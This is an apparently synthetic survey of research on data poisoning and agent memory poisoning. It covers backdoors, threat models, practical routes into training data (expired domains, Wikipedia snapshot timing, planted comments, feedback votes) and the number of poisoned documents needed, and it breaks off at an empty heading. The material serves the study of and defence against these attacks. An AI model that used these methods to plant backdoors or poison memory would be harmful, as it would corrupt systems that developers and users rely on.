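# Poisoning and long-term memory attacks on machine learning systems: the research and its open problems

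## What poisoning and memory attacks are, and what attackers are assumed to control

Training adjusts a machine learning system's internal numbers, called weights, until the system reproduces the patterns in a collection of examples. Data poisoning means tampering with those examples so that the trained system behaves as an attacker wants.

A second kind of attack targets AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a browser or a mail client to take actions, often over many steps. Many agents have a long-term memory that they write to and read from across sessions. In memory poisoning, an attacker causes an agent to store hostile content that affects its later sessions.

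In both attacks, the harm comes some time after the attacker plants the material. Poisoned training data changes the model's weights, which nobody can read as text, while a poisoned memory is usually a sentence or a file that someone who knew about it could open and delete.

### One bad value in a hundred

Suppose a website estimates the price of a service by averaging what visitors report. Ninety-nine honest visitors send values that average 10, for a total of 990. One attacker sends 1,010, which raises the total to 2,000 and doubles the mean from 10 to 20. The poison count is 1, and the poison rate (the poisoned share of the data) is 1%.

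The attacker can also choose what the mean becomes. To shift the mean of n honest values by d, the attacker adds one value equal to the honest mean plus (n + 1) × d. Here, that value is 10 + (100 × 10) = 1,010. With more honest visitors, the same shift takes a more extreme value or more planted ones.

The median barely changes if the honest reports cluster near 10. It is the middle value of the sorted reports, so the attack moves it only from the 50th of the 99 honest values to the midpoint between the 50th and 51st. Raising the planted value to a million moves it no further. To move the median to an arbitrary value, an attacker has to supply about half of all the reports.

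Training a model is more like taking a mean than a median. It usually means finding the weights that minimize the total error over all examples, so every example can shift the result. A value of 1,010 among values near 10 is easy to spot, but much of the research on poisoning concerns examples that have the effect the attacker wants without standing out.

### Where outsiders' text enters training

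A large language model is trained in several stages, and *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes the data used in each. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion weights. Developers cannot choose every source by hand at that scale, so they scrape text from a wide range of sites, and anyone who can publish or edit a web page has some chance of contributing to the training data.

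The later stages of training, called post-training, turn this raw predictor into a useful assistant. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on example requests paired with good answers. This is a form of fine-tuning, which means additional training on a smaller, more specific dataset. In preference training, people compare answers and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first builds a separate reward model that predicts people's choices, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly.

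Post-training datasets are far smaller than the pretraining corpus, and developers can supervise them more closely. Outsiders can still influence them, because developers may rely on many contributors to write and rate examples. A company that downloads a finished model and fine-tunes it adds another dataset and inherits whatever earlier training left in the weights. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, therefore treat each stage as a possible point of attack.

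### Degrading a model, changing one answer, planting a backdoor

Attackers who can alter training data may have different aims. The broadest is to make the model worse at everything, which Vassilev and colleagues call availability poisoning. In an early example from 2008, researchers showed that an attacker could send spam filled with words from ordinary correspondence. A filter trained on those messages began to block legitimate mail, and a filter that does this often enough is useless. Operators usually notice this kind of attack because accuracy falls on any ordinary test.

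Targeted poisoning changes a model's output on a few inputs the attacker picked in advance. For example, it can make a malware detector classify one particular malicious file as safe. Overall accuracy stays about the same, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the change.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a visual pattern or a situation. The attacker adds it to some training examples together with the desired output, and the model learns the association. Anyone who later presents the trigger gets the planted behaviour, even on inputs the attacker never saw. In the NIST taxonomy, backdoors are the only attacks that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use.

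That last requirement fits image classifiers better than language models. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks in which the trigger is a topic or date that naturally occurs in users' requests. For example, if an attacker trains a model to give politically slanted answers to every question about a certain politician, ordinary users trigger the attack when they ask about that politician, and the attacker needs no access after training. Such an attack falls between a targeted attack and a backdoor.

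### From support vector machines to language models

Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers fed fake network traffic to a program that learned to recognise computer worms. Most early work concerned such security software, which has to learn from material that attackers produce.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, turned poisoning into an optimisation problem. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two groups of examples with as wide a margin as it can. Their attacker adds a single point, x_c, with a fixed wrong label, and looks for the position that does the most damage:

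maximise over x_c: L(x_c) = Σ_k max(0, 1 − y_k f(x_k))

Here f is the classifier trained on the clean data plus the planted point x_c, the x_k are validation examples collected by the attacker, and each label y_k is +1 or −1. A term in the sum is zero when the classifier gets an example right by a sufficient margin, and it grows as the prediction gets worse. Because f depends on x_c, each candidate position requires retraining. Biggio and colleagues got around this by calculating how the trained solution shifts when the planted point moves slightly. They could then start from a mislabelled copy of a real example and move it in small steps, each in the direction that raises the error fastest.

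Biggio and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, using 100 training images and pairs such as 7 against 1. In the runs they showed, one planted image raised the error rate from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. Simply mislabelling an image had a much smaller effect. The figures show how much harm one well-placed example can do, but they are weak evidence about large datasets because the training sets were tiny and results varied considerably between runs. The experiments also assumed that the attacker knew the whole training set. Biggio and colleagues called this assumption generally unrealistic, but argued that a real attacker could substitute similar data and that the analysis shows the worst case.

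Five years later, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) first demonstrated a backdoor in a neural network. In its scenario, a customer pays an outside company to train an image classifier, and accepts the network only if its accuracy on test images the customer has held back reaches a set threshold. The dishonest trainer has to produce a network that passes this check but misclassifies any image that carries the trigger.

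This proved easy on handwritten digits with a single bright pixel as the trigger. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's label to over 99% of triggered images. Gu and colleagues then used triggers about the size of a sticky note on a US traffic sign dataset of 8,612 images. Depending on the trigger, the network classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of marked stop signs as speed limit signs. It made the same mistake on a photograph of a real, marked stop sign near their office.

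Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for a network without a backdoor and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the backdoored ones, so the customer's check would probably fail to catch them. A customer who looked at each class separately might have noticed a problem, because a network backdoored with one of the triggers had 76.3% accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs, down from 88.3%. The backdoor also partly survived retraining. When Gu and colleagues adapted a backdoored network to Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones.

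Researchers then applied the same ideas to language models. Fendley and colleagues found 65 papers on poisoning large language models. The first of these attacks used odd words or character strings as triggers, which a reader would notice at once. Later attacks used sentence structure, writing style or subject matter. Attackers also planted a wider range of behaviours, because a language model produces open-ended text. In one experiment Fendley and colleagues describe, 100 to 500 politically slanted answers in the instruction data were enough to bias a model's responses, including on subjects those answers did not cover.

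Researchers don't agree on what counts as poisoning. Some use the term only for supplying bad data to a victim who then trains the model. Others also include attacks in which the attacker alters the training procedure and hands over a finished model. Fendley and colleagues call the first data poisoning and the second model poisoning, but this distinction is hard to apply consistently. They cite *BadNets* as an example of data poisoning, although the attacker in that paper runs the training and, in some of the tests, also changed its settings.

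Attack success rate has a similar problem. It is the share of trials in which the attacker's aim is achieved, and Fendley and colleagues write it as an average over N triggered test inputs:

ASR = (1/N) Σ F(y, M(x))

M is the poisoned model, x is a triggered input, y is its correct label, and F is a score that is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Success is easy to define for a classifier, but for free text F may be a toxicity rating between 0 and 1, so a success rate of 80% in one paper can mean something quite different from 80% in another.

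### How an agent writes, stores and retrieves text

A language model on its own works on the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once, and keeps none of it between sessions. Developers add long-term memory separately. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes this memory as having three parts: a store, a write function that turns material in the context window into an entry, and a retrieval function that selects entries for a given query.

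Agents write to long-term memory in several ways. A user may tell the agent to remember something. The developer may give the agent standing instructions to save whatever seems important. When a conversation grows too long for the context window, the agent keeps a summary of it. Some agents also turn a completed task into a written procedure for next time.

While it works, an agent reads web pages, emails, documents and the output of other programs, which can include content from outsiders. All of this goes into the same context window as the user's words, and the model cannot reliably tell which source a sentence came from. A hostile page may contain a direct instruction to save something to memory, or just a false statement that looks worth saving.

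*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the storage software then indexes entries, compresses and merges them, and eventually discards some. A sentence from a web page can therefore end up surviving only as part of a summary, with no record of its source. When a new request arrives, the system retrieves stored text, usually because it shares keywords with the request or is close to it in meaning, and adds it to the model's input.

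Suppose an assistant is comparing suppliers on the web and reads, on a page controlled by an attacker, that one firm has changed its bank details. It saves a note of this to memory. Three weeks later, the user asks it to pay that firm's invoice. Without any further action by the attacker, the assistant retrieves the note, which now looks like something it already knows. A poisoned procedure can do more harm, because the assistant follows it step by step and may reuse it for every similar task.

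### Prompt injection, memory poisoning and changed weights

Memory poisoning differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working. Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. The hostile text has to be in the context window each time the attacker wants an effect, so the danger normally ends with the session. With memory poisoning, as Dash and colleagues stress, one successful write to memory is enough to affect later sessions.

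Prompt injection and memory poisoning often occur together, because an injected instruction is one way to write to memory. But a poisoned entry need not contain an instruction. A filter that searches for commands will miss a plausible false fact, and Dash and colleagues report that existing defences against prompt injection do not fully cover such attacks.

Poisoned training data changes a model's weights, so it can affect every user of the model, and the developer cannot undo the change by deleting a file. A poisoned memory does not change the weights and affects only the agents that read from the store containing it. Deleting the poisoned entry may not be enough, because summaries that an agent made from it can remain.

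The NIST taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues published in March 2025 has no category for memory poisoning in its index of attacks. They mention memory as a feature that agents may have, and classify the poisoning of a knowledge base (a collection of reference documents that a model searches) under indirect prompt injection. That works well enough when staff maintain the documents, but less well when the agent writes the entries itself, because an attacker then doesn't need to break into the memory store.

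### What the attacker is supposed to have

A threat model is the set of assumptions about an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. An attack's measured success rate depends on these assumptions. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by knowledge as white-box, black-box or grey-box. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what an ordinary user can observe. A grey-box attacker falls in between, and might know the model's design but not its weights.

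An attacker's budget can be stated as a percentage of the training data or as a number of poisoned examples. One per cent of Biggio and colleagues' training set was a single image, but one per cent of 11 trillion tokens is 110 billion tokens, more than any individual could plausibly plant. Recent work on pretraining therefore often states the budget as a number of documents. In 2025 experiments by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, about 250 documents were enough for the attack to succeed at every model size tested.

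Lin and colleagues group published memory attacks by the access the attacker needs. AgentPoison plants records directly in the memory store, MINJA works through ordinary queries, and others need only a web page or document that the agent will read.

| What the attacker controls | Usual goal | Knowledge assumed | Budget | What researchers dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole training process | A backdoor that passes the customer's tests | The model's design and the training data, but not the customer's test set | Any change to data or settings; 10% poisoned images sufficed for digits in *BadNets* | The victim has to outsource training or download the model |
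| A share of the training data | General damage, chosen errors or a backdoor | Anything from the full dataset to nothing | A percentage | Biggio and colleagues call full knowledge of the data generally unrealistic; a small percentage of a web-scale corpus is a vast amount of text |
| A fixed number of pretraining documents | Usually a backdoor | No access to the model; a guess at which pages the developer will collect | A count, such as 250 documents | Whether the documents would get past filtering, and whether the effect would outlast later training |
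| Fine-tuning data | A slant or a backdoor in the assistant's answers | Often the victim's training procedure | Hundreds of examples in some tests | He and colleagues note that developers supervise and clean this data |
| Preference labels | A model that favours harmful answers | No access to the model | 5% of the data in one study, 1% in another | Whether anyone could corrupt as much as 5% |
| Direct writing to the memory store | A planted record that surfaces on chosen requests | Enough about retrieval to predict which records it will select | Under 0.1% of records for AgentPoison | Dash and colleagues call direct access a strong assumption |
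| Queries only | A record that the agent writes itself and later uses for someone else | Terms that the victim is likely to use | Ordinary use of the service | Attacker and victim have to share a store |
| A page, email or document that the agent reads | A false fact or harmful procedure in memory | Public documentation; neither the model nor the store's contents | One successful write | Whether the agent will save the text and later retrieve it |

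The sharpest objection to the training rows comes from He and colleagues, who reviewed the threat models in earlier papers and found that most assume the attacker has partial access to the data without showing how anyone would get it. Their main example is Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models. Meta took much of the pretraining text from the web but filtered it for safety and quality, and it supervised the creation of the post-training data. Poison that gets through also has to survive training stages that the attacker can neither see nor control, and He and colleagues cite experiments in which preference training weakened the effect of poisoned instruction data.

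The argument is strongest for post-training data, which developers commission and inspect, and weaker for web text. Quality and safety filters remove badly written or offensive pages, but a page with a planted association can be fluent and inoffensive. Vassilev and colleagues warn that poisoned items in a large corpus may be very difficult to find, although they also consider poisoning hard to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over training.

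The dispute over preference labels is whether an attacker could corrupt enough of them. Fendley and colleagues report that the first team to poison these labels had to corrupt at least 5% of the data and doubted that this was practical. A later team needed only 1% in some cases. A contractor who rates a large share of the comparisons might be able to corrupt that much, but an outsider has no obvious way to do so.

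Real incidents suggest that attackers have easy access to systems that keep learning from whatever the public sends them, because they don't have to break in. Vassilev and colleagues list three such cases. Users of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot released on Twitter in 2016, corrupted it in less than 24 hours. Spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's filter. And someone submitted altered samples of a ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform so that VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, would misclassify that family.

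An agent with long-term memory is vulnerable in much the same way, because its work includes reading strangers' text and what it reads changes its future behaviour. The last row of the table is therefore the most natural assumption for agents working on the open web. Dash and colleagues adopt this assumption and rule out attackers who can edit the memory store, pose as the user or share a memory with the victim.

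The weaker attacker needs more things to go right, though. The agent has to write an entry to memory, the entry has to say what the attacker intended, and a later request has to retrieve it. Papers that count only cases in which the earlier steps worked can make an attack look more reliable than it is. Lin and colleagues report that InjecMEM, an attack that needs a single interaction with the agent, succeeded in 76.6% of the cases in which the agent retrieved the planted entry, but in 35.6% when cases of failed retrieval were also counted.

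## How poisoned text reaches training data

A hostile page poisons training data only if its text gets through several steps after the attacker publishes it. A crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, has to visit the page. Other software then extracts the readable text from the page's code, and filters discard whatever looks like spam, a duplicate or poor writing. Some developers also have a language model rewrite the remaining text. The attacker controls none of these steps and can only guess how most of them work.

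In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested the usual assumption that an attacker can alter the training set. They found two ways someone with little money and no inside access could get material of their choice into widely used datasets.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, so anyone who wants to train on one has to download the images from those addresses. Domain registrations sometimes lapse, and an attacker can then buy the domain and put a different image at the old address. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the attacker's image with the original caption.

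In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, for $60 a year. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and some of the domains hosting its images had expired by the time it came out. On that day, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether people still downloaded these datasets by buying six expired domains for each one and logging the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The model gave a chosen image the attacker's label in 60% of tests. They also looked for signs of earlier attacks by searching two datasets for domains where both the owner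 and the images had changed. The only match belonged to a speculator serving advertisements.

Poisoned text can also reach training data through Wikipedia. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but AI developers train on snapshots of the site that Wikipedia publishes regularly. If a false edit is live when the snapshot software copies the article, it stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the site five minutes later. The software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could use the previous snapshot to predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within half an hour.

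A malicious Wikipedia edit is most likely to end up in a snapshot if it is made shortly beforehand, when volunteers have little time to undo it. Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of editing records that, with the best timing, 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the English snapshot. They made no edits themselves, and they expected Wikipedia's editing limits and bans to keep a real attacker below that figure. Their estimates were higher for most of the other languages they examined, reaching 25.3%.

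Both routes have partial fixes. The publisher of an image list can add a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that no longer matches if the image changes. The maintainers of six datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned them. But harmless changes, such as resizing, also break the match. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted moderators' corrections before release. They estimated that a one-day delay would catch 90% of vandalism, while a five-minute delay would catch 50%.

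### How many planted comments get through

Wikipedia is a small part of modern training data. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus, while 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked for a way into that much larger share and chose comment sections, where strangers can add text to pages they don't own. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the chance that an attempt on a random page puts poison in the finished corpus:

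P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Each probability after the first applies only to pages that passed the previous step. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. In stored copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the copies through the text extraction tool and filters used for Dolma 3. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.)

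To get n poisoned documents into the corpus, an attacker has to try about n/p pages, where p is this probability. For the 250 documents that sufficed in the backdoor experiments mentioned earlier, that is 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Pages the attacker tries | | 190,000 |
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 4,645 |
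| The page passes rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked sites | 28.8% | 1,338 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 255 |

Most attempts fail because the page has nowhere to post a comment. An attacker who skipped those pages would need about 6,500 successful comments, which is not many for automated posting software.

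The filters evaluate whole pages, so a planted comment has little effect on whether a page passes. When the extracted pages kept their original comments, 7.2% passed, which Graf and colleagues do not consider significantly different from the rate with planted comments. They also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived, but this did not significantly improve survival.

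The 3.4% is probably too high as a measure of where an attacker could post, because many comment sections require an account. In a different sample, Graf and colleagues found comment forms open to anyone on 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%. If the attacker could use only those, the inclusion rate would drop to about 0.03%, and getting 250 documents included would take around 820,000 attempts. Some sites also block automated posting in ways that can't be seen in a stored copy of the page. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, but they confirmed on private installations of the blogging software WordPress that an anonymous comment shows up in the extracted text.

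Poisoned text that enters the corpus helps the attacker only if it changes the model. When Graf and colleagues trained small models on such comments, the models shifted towards the planted opinions, although later training removed much of the effect.

### Why advertisements failed, and what rewriting removes

Anyone, including an attacker, can pay an ad network to place text on other people's sites, but Graf and colleagues found that this text doesn't reach the corpus. Common Crawl saves a page's code without running the scripts that fetch the advertisements. Of more than a million ad slots in the stored pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement.

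Some crawlers run the scripts, so Graf and colleagues revisited 10,000 pages with one that does. Most of the ad slots filled, but 75.9% of the ad units sat in separate frames, whose contents the browser hides from the rest of the page. Another 5.6% contained ordinary text, all of it Google's automatic topic links or stray code.

A comment that passes the filters may still have to survive rewriting, which some developers use to turn messy web pages into cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase about 300 documents for each of four kinds of poison:

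- Claims that one company or product is better than another survived in 65.3% of documents.
- Random characters, meant to teach the model to answer with gibberish, survived in 1.2%.
- Word-for-word repetitions of the question, meant to teach the model to reveal its instructions, survived in 1.0%.
- Harmful answers, meant to make the model comply with dangerous requests, survived in 70.0%, but the trigger that came with them survived in only 6.7%.

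Rewriting pages before training therefore defends fairly well against backdoors with odd-looking triggers, but poorly against fluent falsehoods. If a developer trained only on rewritten pages, an attacker who relied on that trigger would need about 15 times as many attempts.

### Contractors, shared datasets and users' votes

Contractors who write or rank answers for post-training can poison the data directly, without going through a web crawler. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) poisoned the preference rankings used to train a reward model so that it favoured answers expressing a chosen sentiment about a chosen entity. They then trained a language model on the answers the reward model rated highest. When the chosen sentiment was positive, three rounds of this training were enough in most cases to make the language model express it in response to at least 95% of test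 prompts. The attack failed whenever the reward model preferred the poisoned answer to a good one less than 82.8% of the time.

Developers also download datasets that other people have assembled, and inherit any poison in them. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, studied attacks on instruction data, which developers often share this way. Poison can also pass from one dataset to another. Carlini and colleagues found that few people downloaded the largest LAION lists in full, but others had built smaller datasets from them that still contained expired addresses.

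Ordinary users can influence training through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, because AI companies periodically update their models on those votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can exploit this without being able to write the model's answers. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and votes for the false one when it appears. Training on those votes makes the false statement more likely even when someone asks about the subject in the normal way, and every user gets the updated model.

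Hillel and colleagues simulated this on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with 2,000 votes, 200 of them from the attacker. They tested the model with questions that offered one true and one false answer. The model chose a false description of an invented animal 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had included the test question in the request. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The number of malicious votes mattered more than their share. With 100 malicious votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the rate was still 73%.

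The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With up to 5,000 votes, as many as 40% of them malicious, the model went back to its original answers about both the animal and the news. It took 5,000 malicious votes out of 10,000 to get false statements into 16% of answers. Insecure code, however, appeared in 60% of open-ended coding answers after only 200 malicious votes. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to push a model towards something it already does than to teach it a new fact.

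Hillel and colleagues also describe the results under a second training method as comparable, but the figures they report for it are far lower, at 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones. A company could limit the votes it accepts from one account or discard suspicious requests, safeguards the researchers could not test in commercial products.

### Campaigns aimed at AI systems

Some people now publish corrupt text in the hope that AI companies will train on it. In January 2026, Futurism described Poison Fountain, a project that tries to get companies' crawlers to collect sabotaged data. A source told *The Register* that the project's members work for major US AI companies. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) reports that r/poison, a Reddit group started the same month, had 46,000 followers by August, and that the false posts imitate personal stories, which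 AI developers particularly want. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of this material has entered a training set, or whether it has affected a model.

The best-known success of such groups came in June 2026, when the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Schurter (2026), in *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben*, attributes this to deliberate sabotage by Reddit users who wanted to draw attention to problems with AI. The false statement probably did not come from training data, since an AI search tool looks up web pages when someone asks a question and can repeat a false post that no model has trained on.

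How quickly a chatbot repeats planted text can help show whether it learned the text in training or found it through a web search. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier on Security) quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a fake ranking of the best hot-dog-eating technology reporters. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later, too soon for a new model to have been trained on it, so they probably found it by searching. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that peptide sellers also spammed a forum for biohackers to influence chatbots' answers. If the chatbots only look such posts up, deleting the posts should end the effect.

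Propaganda could have a more lasting influence because there is so much of it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, explains that its developers filter Russian-language pages on certain topics especially strictly because the Russian state spreads propaganda online in dozens of languages and suppresses opposing views at home. The paper treats this as a risk to the model, not as a measured effect.

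In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, with news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, and in up to 24% of documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a blocklist of official outlets would miss most of them.

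Waight and colleagues then continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model, on state-scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese text had a smaller effect in the same direction. The experiment is not evidence that anyone set out to manipulate chatbots, and Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been unintentional.

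The same mechanism could be stronger in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of all web data in several such languages, with the highest share in Uyghur. Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker could saturate the text available in a small language more easily than in English.

### What outsiders cannot know about the filters

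HalfLife's 0.13% applies to one open pipeline. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation for the leading laboratories, which don't disclose enough about which sites their crawlers visit, how strict their quality filters are or how much of the text they rewrite. Graf and colleagues recommend removing comments or filtering them separately. At a laboratory that already removes comments, the extraction rate could be close to zero instead of 71.9%, while filters looser than Dolma 3's would let more planted comments through.

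Testing a finished model gives only limited evidence of what it was trained on. Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them. That suggests the phrases were in the training data. A failed completion is much weaker evidence that a phrase was absent, because a model can train on a text without memorising it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a laboratory's filters removed a planted document.

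## How many poisoned examples an attack needs

Suppose 250 poisoned documents get past the filters and into a training set. If the attack's success depends on the share of the training set that is poisoned, doubling the amount of ordinary text halves the attacker's influence, and the largest models are the hardest to poison because they usually train on the most text. If success depends on the number of poisoned documents, the extra text gives no protection. It may even help the attacker, because collecting more pages gives outsiders more places to plant a document.

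Earlier work on pretraining measured the amount of poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters. Poisoning 0.1% of the data was enough for three of their four attacks to have a measurable effect that lasted through post-training. For an attack that makes the model produce gibberish, 0.001% was enough. But they trained every model on the same amount of text, so the number of poisoned examples always rose with their share of the data, and the results could not show which of the two mattered.

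### The 250-document experiments

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They trained each of the eight combinations of model size and data amount with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions, using three random seeds for each setup, for 72 models in total.

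The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining. They could not have done that with a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, since a model without safety training continues harmful text anyway. They measured the perplexity of the model's output, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They compared it with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

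The attack raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but failed at every size with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens.

| Parameters | Training text | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
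| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

A fixed threshold for the poison rate can't explain why some runs failed. In the smallest model's standard dataset, 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, even though they made up 0.0014% of the text, almost nine times the share that worked in the largest model.

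The comparison across sizes has a weakness, though, because model size and training data grew together. Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and, according to Souly and colleagues, concluded that larger ones were more susceptible. The runs with half and double the usual text varied the data at a fixed model size, and the amount of clean data still made little difference. But these runs cover only a fourfold range of data, on the two smallest models.

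### Language switching and poison per batch

Gibberish is easy to cause, since the model only has to stop making sense, so Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To reduce the computing needed, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a saved copy. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

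The amount of clean text the model had already seen made no difference either. The researchers took copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of ordinary training, where a batch is the group of examples (here 1,024 sequences) a model processes before it updates its weights. They trained each copy on the same poisoned text at the same learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Four fully poisoned batches were enough to plant the backdoor in all three copies.

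Four such batches contain 4,096 poisoned sequences, far more than 250. The behaviours differ, but so does how the poisoned examples were spread across batches. When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the attack needed a larger total. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of updates that include poison. A hundred poisoned examples influence only one update if they share a batch, but a hundred updates if each is in a separate batch. The researchers expect this effect to matter little in a real attack, where poisoned documents would rarely share a batch.

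### Fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how often the attack succeeded. They also planted the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

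They fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results, where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

ASR ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Solving for the β that gives a chosen success rate s shows how slowly the requirement grows:

β = [ln ln(n/2) − ln ln(1/s)] / ln(1/0.9)

Increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about five. The formula's constants are rounded and other formulas would fit the same data, so it is only a rough guide to how the number needed grows and can't give an exact count.

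The learning rate made a much bigger difference. When Souly and colleagues cut it to a sixteenth of its original value, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 in a training set of 1,000. The order of the examples also mattered. Poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through training, and were mostly ineffective when they all came at the start and clean training followed.

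The number of poisoned examples needed also varies between attacks. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), 90 poisoned samples gave an average success rate of 91%. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) separately varied the number of poisoned examples and their share of the training data in 161 fine-tuning runs on an agent. The number of examples, rather than their share, determined whether a backdoor worked, and no attack succeeded with fewer than 750. These experiments used different models and settings, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from the behaviour each attack tried to implant.

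### When clean data strengthens the poison

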